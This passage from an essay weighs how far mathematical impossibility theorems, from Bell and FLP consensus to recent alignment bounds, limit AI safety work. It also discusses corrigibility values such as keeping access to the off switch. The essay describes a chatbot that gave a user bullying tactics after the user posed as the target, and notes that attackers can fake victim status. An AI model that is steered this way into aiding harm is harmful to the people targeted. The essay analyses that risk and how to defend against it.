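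is always 2 or −2, because one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly measured values above 2. At least one premise must therefore be false of the real world, whatever anyone thinks of Bell. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) recalls the philosopher Abner Shimony's name for this kind of work, "experimental metaphysics".

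Bell's theorem rules out different things depending on what someone is trying to do. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) argues that such results lose their force if the aim is to build a classical device that reproduces the quantum statistics, because the device's two halves could, for example, exchange messages. Ingham similarly distinguishes Arrow's theorem from its applications.

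### Premises that nobody listed

Dardashti describes a no-go theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions. The contradiction doesn't show which of them to give up, but physicists have often given up the goal. Some of the assumptions may be unstated because they belong to the mathematics used to represent the problem.

In the 1960s, for instance, physicists wanted to combine the symmetries of space and time with those that relate different kinds of particles. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, only a trivial combination is possible, and most work on the problem stopped. By 1974 three groups had found non-trivial combinations, now called supersymmetry, by representing symmetries with a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had assumed. None of the groups had set out to evade the theorem, and their first papers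 didn't mention it.

Dardashti concludes that impossibility theorems are at first poor reasons to stop a research programme, and are more useful as a guide to which assumptions to vary. This is good advice for theorems about AI too. A reward model's single score per response is a choice of representation, like Coleman and Mandula's algebra, and Nash learning avoids the limit on scores by not using them. But Dardashti's main examples are theorems that people eventually got around, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Turing's halting theorem has held since 1936 under every realistic model of computation anyone has proposed. Dardashti accepts that a theorem becomes a stronger reason to stop once people have tried and failed to get around it by varying its assumptions.

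### Computers that cannot be sure to agree

Computer scientists handled one of their own impossibility theorems much better. Suppose several computers hold copies of a database and must all accept or all reject a transaction. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic method can guarantee a decision if even one computer might crash. The proof assumes that every message arrives eventually but can take any amount of time, and that the computers can't use clocks. A computer that receives no messages from another therefore can't determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

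The proof has two steps. First, there is always a starting position from which either decision is still possible. Second, from any such position, some order of delivering the messages leads to another undecided position, without withholding any message forever. Repeating the second step keeps the computers undecided indefinitely. The proof doesn't establish how often a real network would deliver its messages in such an order.

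Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They recommended making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the computers finish with probability 1. They also gave a method that works if most of the computers are running at the start and none crashes later, so much of the difficulty comes from crashes during the process.

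Engineers have followed both recommendations. Many systems use timeouts, which treat a computer as failed if it stays silent for too long. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft ensure that a wrong guess about a failure can delay a decision but can't make two computers decide differently. Michael Ben-Or's 1983 method instead has the computers toss coins when they are stuck. With five computers, each round has at least a 1 in 16 chance of bringing them into agreement, so the chance that they are still stuck after 100 rounds is at most (15/16)^100, or about 0.16%.

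Someone who dismissed the theorem because computers agree all the time would miss that every method it covers has a period in which one slow computer can make all the others wait, which engineers have to plan for.

### What each side owes

In these disputes, a defender claims that a theorem limits a real system or practice, and a critic denies it. Both must support their position with more than the proof.

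A defender should restate the theorem's premises for the actual system. If a theorem about certification assumes that a checker has to classify every program, the defender has to show that the operator needs this rather than a list of approved programs. The defender should also estimate how often the failure happens and how much harm it does, and say what people should do differently, as Fischer and colleagues did when they told engineers to change their assumptions about timing or accept a probabilistic guarantee. A theorem that gives nobody a reason to change anything is a weak argument about oversight, though it may still be good mathematics.

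A critic should name the premise that fails, give evidence that it fails in practice, and give a reason to expect that it will keep failing when somebody would benefit from making it true. For example, cycles are rare in surveys of national elections, but an agenda-setter can look for one, and training can select for a reward model's rare errors.

A critic who replies that a theorem covers "only the worst case" hasn't disputed a specific premise or offered any data. The critic may be right, as was the case for file compression, but still has to find out what the usual inputs are and who chooses them. Arguing "It's proved, so the project is hopeless" is no better, since even if the proof is flawless, the failure it shows to be unavoidable could be as small as one extra bit.

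How much evidence each side needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A critic who thinks that some theorem doesn't matter for a spam filter needs little evidence. If an agent could damage a hospital's records, it would be reasonable to ask the critic for tests in which people try to make the agent fail.

### Does pretraining make human values cheap to learn?

A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows how these standards work in practice. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi summarizes two of his papers. The first models alignment as a conversation. There are N agents, who may be people or AIs, and M objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness. The agents exchange messages until their expectations about every objective probably agree to within ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at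 least about

> M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable.

The conclusion requires an estimate of M. For one person and one AI, with a million separate values and an ε of one in a thousand, the formula gives 40 million bits, ignoring the constant. That is about five megabytes, less than many phone photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi mentions this as a worst case but does not show that human values require it.

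A commenter objected on different grounds. If the text used in pretraining, the stage before developers train a model to be helpful, already contains nearly everything about human values, developers may only need to supply a short pointer to the right part of what the model has learned. This is the right kind of objection because it challenges the step from "many bits" to "too expensive", but it still needs evidence that a short pointer would be enough.

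Nayebi answered that pretraining doesn't evade the bound. A pointer works only if the model has already learned what the possible values are, so that information has to come in during pretraining instead. He is right about the total amount of information, but the objection was about how hard it is to supply, which his answer doesn't address.

The commenter accepted the point about the total but replied that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. By the commenter's estimate, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens supplies about 10^15 bits, which is roughly the size of the raw tokens. A good compressor would reduce that to perhaps 10^14. Even if only one in a thousand of those bits concerned values, 10^11 would remain, 2,500 times as many as in the example with a million values. So the commenter has the stronger argument on this first bound unless M is extremely large.

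But the objection doesn't address Nayebi's second bound, which he considers more important in practice. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the work required grows in proportion to D, the number of states that the objectives might depend on. For agents with limited computing power who learn from samples, it can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. A situation with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10^30 states, far too many for any training text to cover one by one. A model can handle them only if values are regular enough for it to generalize from the states it has seen. Values seem likely to be that regular for many everyday judgements, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence about the rare and dangerous ones.

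The commenter would also have to show that the pointer keeps working when training rewards other behavior, because a model may accurately represent what people value and still not act on it.

Nayebi recommends that developers choose a small set of values for each use. His *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a general set, designed to keep an AI open to correction. In strict order of priority, the values are deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. No amount of success at the task can therefore make up for disabling the switch.

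Another commenter doubted that ranking the values in a strict order would work, because if an agent is even slightly uncertain, one option will nearly always look a tiny bit better on the first value, and the agent will never consider the other values. Nayebi replied that the safety values are tests of the next step rather than long-range goals. Waiting for approval, for example, completely satisfies the first one. The commenter agreed that this works in the formal model and that the remaining problem is to build an AI that really treats those values as tests of the next step. This exchange got further than the one about pretraining because both sides agreed on which assumption still needs work.

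### Research programmes declared impossible

Some researchers claim far more. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that any useful neural network must have catastrophic failures nearly everywhere. (A universal approximator is a family of functions flexible enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as we like.) Yao then derives corollaries that supposedly "eliminate entire research programs". These programs include AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge, and interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Yao also concludes, in another corollary, that any AI that could solve alignment would itself be unaligned.

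The argument fails well before the corollaries. "Catastrophic" here means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees fits this definition but isn't dangerous. To conclude that sudden changes are harmful, Yao would need a premise about what the outputs do.

The ability to approximate any function also doesn't mean that a particular trained network has learned a bad one. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval too, but x² is well behaved. Yao tries to close this gap with a theorem by Hassler Whitney, interpreting it to mean that almost every smooth function has sudden changes densely packed everywhere. Whitney showed nearly the opposite, that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds only along curves and cusps only at isolated points, which take up no area.

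Yao's evidence from real networks is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. They are a real weakness, but they don't support Yao's conclusion that the tasks themselves are full of sudden changes that a useful model has to learn. The correct answer for an imperceptibly altered picture of a cat is still "cat", so the sudden change is in the network, and a better network could do without it.

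A reader can find one more error without following any proof. Yao's bound on the share of inputs at which a network is safe is proportional to

> exp(−αC / δ^d),

where C is the network's complexity, α is a positive constant, d is the number of input dimensions and δ is the distance over which the output has to stay stable. Stability over a shorter distance is easier to achieve, so the share should rise as δ shrinks. In this formula it falls towards zero.

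An earlier paper by the same author, *The Alignment Trap* (2025), is easier to answer because it lists its assumptions. One of them is that society's tolerance for error approaches zero as AI becomes more capable. This describes a limit, and the tolerance for any actual system is above zero, even if it is only one in a billion. The paper opens with a weaker argument, that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that a safe model needs examples covering every rule completely, which nobody could produce without such a list. The same reasoning would imply that no model could learn to recognize cats, because nobody can list all the rules for recognizing them either.

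Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* is a useful contrast because it lists claims it does not make. It does not claim that finite rules are impossible, since each rule it studies has a short, exact statement and lacks only a complete checking procedure. It also does not claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and it does not estimate how likely agents are to do harm. The list is credible because Pérez-Acle also measures how often random programs cause trouble and describes what a gatekeeper can still guarantee.

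### Reading a new result

The same standards apply to a theorem so new that nobody has had much time to dispute it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, which Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues published in October 2026, starts with a familiar problem. A chatbot refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the target of such a plan and asked what to look out for, the chatbot listed the tactics. Someone planning to bully a coworker could get the same list by pretending to be the target.

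Conitzer and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a potential victim, the guard. Whatever one gains, the other loses. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice, but it can't tell who is asking, so both players get the same advice. The theorem is that if the advice always gives the guard enough information to find the best strategy, it also gives the attacker enough to find theirs in every game.

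For example, suppose a guard can protect one of two houses, and a successful burglary causes a loss of 3 at the first house and 1 at the second. The guard's best strategy is to protect the first house three quarters of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 wherever the burglar goes. If the burglar attacks the first house with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q when the guard is at the first house and 3q when the guard is at the second. The burglar's best strategy makes these two losses equal, so q is 1/4. This game is easy to solve, but in a large one the hard part is finding which options are worth using. Once the AI's advice reveals which options are worth using for the guard, the burglar only has to solve some linear equations to find his own best strategy.

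The main theorem assumes that the players can solve linear equations but may be unable to solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That is an odd limit for a real attacker, because these games are linear programs and a laptop can solve quite large ones. A second version uses a harder problem, in which the guard divides resources of different strengths between two targets. No fast method solves every case unless P = NP, though many practical cases are easy. Most real attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of computing power.

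The theorem also doesn't show that public advice makes the guard worse off. In the example, a guard who follows the advice can expect to lose at most 0.75, even if the burglar has also read it. Without advice, a guard who divides the time equally between the houses could expect to lose 1.5 to a burglar who always attacks the first. Public advice does hurt a guard who would otherwise have expected to lose less than 0.75 to an incompetent burglar, and it may hurt people who never ask for it. How common those cases are is an empirical question.

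Conitzer and colleagues also study players who lack information rather than computing power, and here public advice can favour the guard. One of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the guard in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. The guard wins half the time on average if the AI reveals nothing or everything, but three quarters of the time if the AI announces the situation only when knowing it helps the guard. This resembles telling people how to fix a vulnerability without explaining how to exploit it. This approach works only if the AI knows which facts favour which side, and finding the best policy can be computationally hard.

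An AI that wants to help can do harm just by being present. In one of the paper's examples, a guard is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker chooses a minor attack, and the guard's payoff is 2. If an AI that can publicly prove a guard's strength is added, it will do so whenever the guard is strong, which deters the attack and gives the guard 3. But the AI's silence then reveals that a guard is weak, and the weak guard suffers a major attack and gets −10. The guard's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance never to comment on anyone's strength, which is an argument for fixed policies on some questions instead of case-by-case helpfulness.

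The practical recommendations come from relaxing the premises. Developers can vet users, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done by first giving some frontier models only to approved organizations. An AI can ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. It can also give less precise advice, but Conitzer and colleagues expect market pressure to discourage this, because honest users want the best answer.

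A critic could therefore reject the theorem's premise that the AI can't tell who is asking, and vetting is evidence that it sometimes can. But attackers have a strong incentive to pose as victims. They can invent experiences or behave well for weeks to get one valuable answer, so the critic would have to show that this is more trouble than the answer is worth to them. A defender of the theorem should measure how much a chatbot's answers help attackers and how much they help guards. One way would be to give the same answers to a team of each and compare both with teams that got none.
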